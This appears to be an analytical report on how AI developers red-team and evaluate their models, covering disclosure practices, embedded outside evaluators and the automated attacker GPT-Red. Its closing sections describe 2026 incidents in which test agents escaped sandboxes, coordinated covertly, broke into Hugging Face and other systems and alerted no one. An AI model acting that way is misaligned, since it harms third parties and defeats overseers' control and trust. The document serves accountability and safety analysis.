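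The developers' publications did little to clear this up. They gave examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases, and only Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks. None published the complete cost of the tests. A company has good reason to withhold a working attack on a public model, but that reason doesn't apply to the cost of the tests or a list of the risks nobody examined.

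Feffer and colleagues propose questions for testers to answer. Before testing, they should state which version of the model they are testing and how much risk would be acceptable. Afterwards, they should state who will fix the problems and how anyone will check the fix. In its white paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about such work and offers its way of describing findings as a partial response. The team's five headings make its findings easier to compare with one another, but they don't cover the acceptable level of risk or the result of a retest, which a customer would probably most want to know.

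*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that AI red-teaming has become too narrow. Red-teaming began as a way to question whether a whole plan was sound, while AI red teams mostly look for technical flaws in models. This criticism applies less to Microsoft than to developers who test only models, because most of its red team's targets were finished products and one of the team's published findings was an outdated video component. Even so, the team tests products that the company has already decided to build.

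### Bing Chat after its release

Thorough testing is of limited use if the company releases the product regardless of the results. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's Red Teaming GPT-4 and other AI models*, Bing Chat was an odd example for Microsoft to give of extensive red-teaming. The chatbot gave abusive replies after its launch, and Microsoft soon had to limit how much people could chat with it. The outlet also writes that OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft not to launch too early and that Microsoft knowingly launched an unsafe version, but offers no evidence of what Microsoft's managers knew.

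The testers may have missed the behaviour, in which case Microsoft needed better tests, or they may have reported it and managers launched anyway, in which case better tests would have changed nothing. Microsoft's account of its weekly rounds is consistent with both explanations. The reported warning slightly favours the second, because it would mean that somebody had raised concerns before the launch. Microsoft's later advice on defences includes limiting "conversational drift", where a chat gradually goes off course, so the company had recognised the general problem by then, but its users had already encountered the abuse.

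Feffer and colleagues studied six cases and found none in which the developer decided against a release. They suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it. Six cases taken from public reports can't settle the matter, though. A company that shelved a model after a bad test would have little reason to report it.

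Two decisions in 2026 show that companies sometimes hold a model back. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release in April because of the model's hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI paused development of its Astra model to improve security, but it had released Astra models by November.

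Both companies worried that their models were too capable. Wright remarks that even the hacks their models carried out that summer were good publicity, because they demonstrated the models' power. Holding back a rude chatbot would not bring a company that kind of publicity. The two decisions are therefore weak evidence that a company would have cancelled a product like Bing Chat.

### What $25,000 buys

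Microsoft accepts that its own testers miss some risks. In his July 2026 announcement of the External Red Team Alliance, Siva Kumar wrote that many of the riskiest failures require expertise that "no single internal team can fully replicate". He compared this to ordinary computer security, where independent researchers routinely find risks that a product's maker would not.

Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents as part of the alliance. The two recipients that have disclosed the amount each got $25,000. One is a group at NYU (2026) that studies the longer-term risks of highly capable language models. The other is Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). If all 18 labs got the same amount, Microsoft gave $450,000 in total. A $25,000 gift would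 not pay for one doctoral student for a year at most American universities.

The gifts are unrestricted, so a lab can spend the money on work that embarrasses Microsoft, but Microsoft chose the labs and can decide whether to give again. Tseng came to the university from a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's AI safety work. Her background shows how close some of these outside researchers are to the company. It isn't evidence of bias, and someone who knows a company from the inside may be a better critic of it.

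Researchers who receive $25,000 can attack a Copilot as any customer can, but the gift alone doesn't let them test it before release or read what the red team found. In the second part of the alliance, outside specialists join the red team's operations. They would presumably see more, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't include the terms on which they could publish.

### Evaluators inside the company

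Companies usually attach conditions to the access they give outside assessors. Under the arrangements that OpenAI described in November 2025, assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved whatever they published. Its sample contract treated both the results from unreleased models and the contract's own terms as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay assessors regardless of what they found, and some declined payment.

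In autumn 2026, two developers went further and let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" in October for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

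In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research published its own account of the arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

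| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, working on training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Claims based on talks with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or separate evidence |
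| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, rejects that description in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

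OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that standards are missing. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more.

The four assessors also differ in how independent they are. METR is searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for success, for misbehaviour that the company's monitors missed. It can set its own priorities. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing, equipment and office space.

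Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture, one of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic admits that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

METR's November report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives an idea of how redaction works in practice. It covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not red teaming, but it was published under the same kind of terms. The report gives its main conclusions about risk freely, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this and to list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

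When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied by letter that the missing information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would not give the information to the committee either. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off.

Anthropic had cut nothing from an earlier METR review, even though it had the right to veto the whole text. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, so they had less confidential information to reveal. METR's greater access in the later review gave it better grounds for its conclusions but made them harder for readers to check.

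### An attacker that outsiders can't use

Outside testers also have less computing power than the companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, explains that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, learns by playing against other models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defending models earn one when they fend it off, so each side has to keep improving. OpenAI says it used some of its largest ever computing runs for this training. It also says that GPT-Red found a type of attack its staff had never seen, which they call a "fake chain of thought" (a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

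OpenAI used GPT-Red to make its GPT-5.6 models more resistant to prompt injection, and it considers GPT-Red too dangerous to release. That seems sensible, since criminals would want it too. But outsiders can't find out what GPT-Red tends to miss, and no university lab could afford to build an equivalent. Outsiders can still attack the finished models with their own methods, which is worth doing because a model trained against one attacker may have learned mostly to resist that attacker's usual attacks.

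### When the tests did the damage

Constantin's article appeared on 15 July 2026. The next day Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an unknown attacker had broken into its systems. The attacker turned out to be a large group of OpenAI's agents that had escaped from an internal test of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

Wright (2026), in *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack*, reports that OpenAI had turned down its usual safeguards for the test and had accidentally given one agent an impossible task, to open online files from a sealed environment with no internet connection. The agents began to share notes through a software installation tool, organised themselves, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. No agent alerted OpenAI's researchers, who learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face had published its post. No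 outsider had attacked the agents, so it isn't clear that better resistance to prompt injection would have helped.

Anthropic announced later in July that Claude had also got out of test environments and accessed the live systems of three organisations. Wright suggests that these intrusions might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not disclosed its own less than two weeks earlier.

Other incidents came from simpler mistakes, and they show that bringing in outsiders doesn't by itself make testing safer. Irregular, an outside security firm that tests models for several developers, accidentally left test environments connected to the internet. In an OpenAI test, the made-up target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Pearl (2026) reports in *Uh-Oh. Which Company’s AI Model Is Reportedly a Hacker Now, Too?* that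 a Meta model Irregular was testing exploited a flaw in another company's service.

Irregular suspended its evaluations, notified the companies involved and began to build new safeguards. OpenAI paused Astra to allow time for stricter controls and more secure test environments. Anthropic responded to the incidents by briefly stopping its internal tests, which it restarted after looking for and repairing weaknesses in its environments. It also paused outside evaluations of unreleased models' hacking abilities, and at the end of August it gave no date for resuming them.

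Apollo Research draws the opposite lesson in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, so evaluators need to work inside the company. Apollo was trying to become such an evaluator at the time, but its point about timing is sound, since one of the two models was still unreleased. It is less certain that evaluators inside the company would have noticed anything, because OpenAI's own researchers didn't. Outsiders were more clearly useful afterwards, when METR and the research group Redwood Research published their own analyses of the incident. METR found that no agent had raised the alarm.
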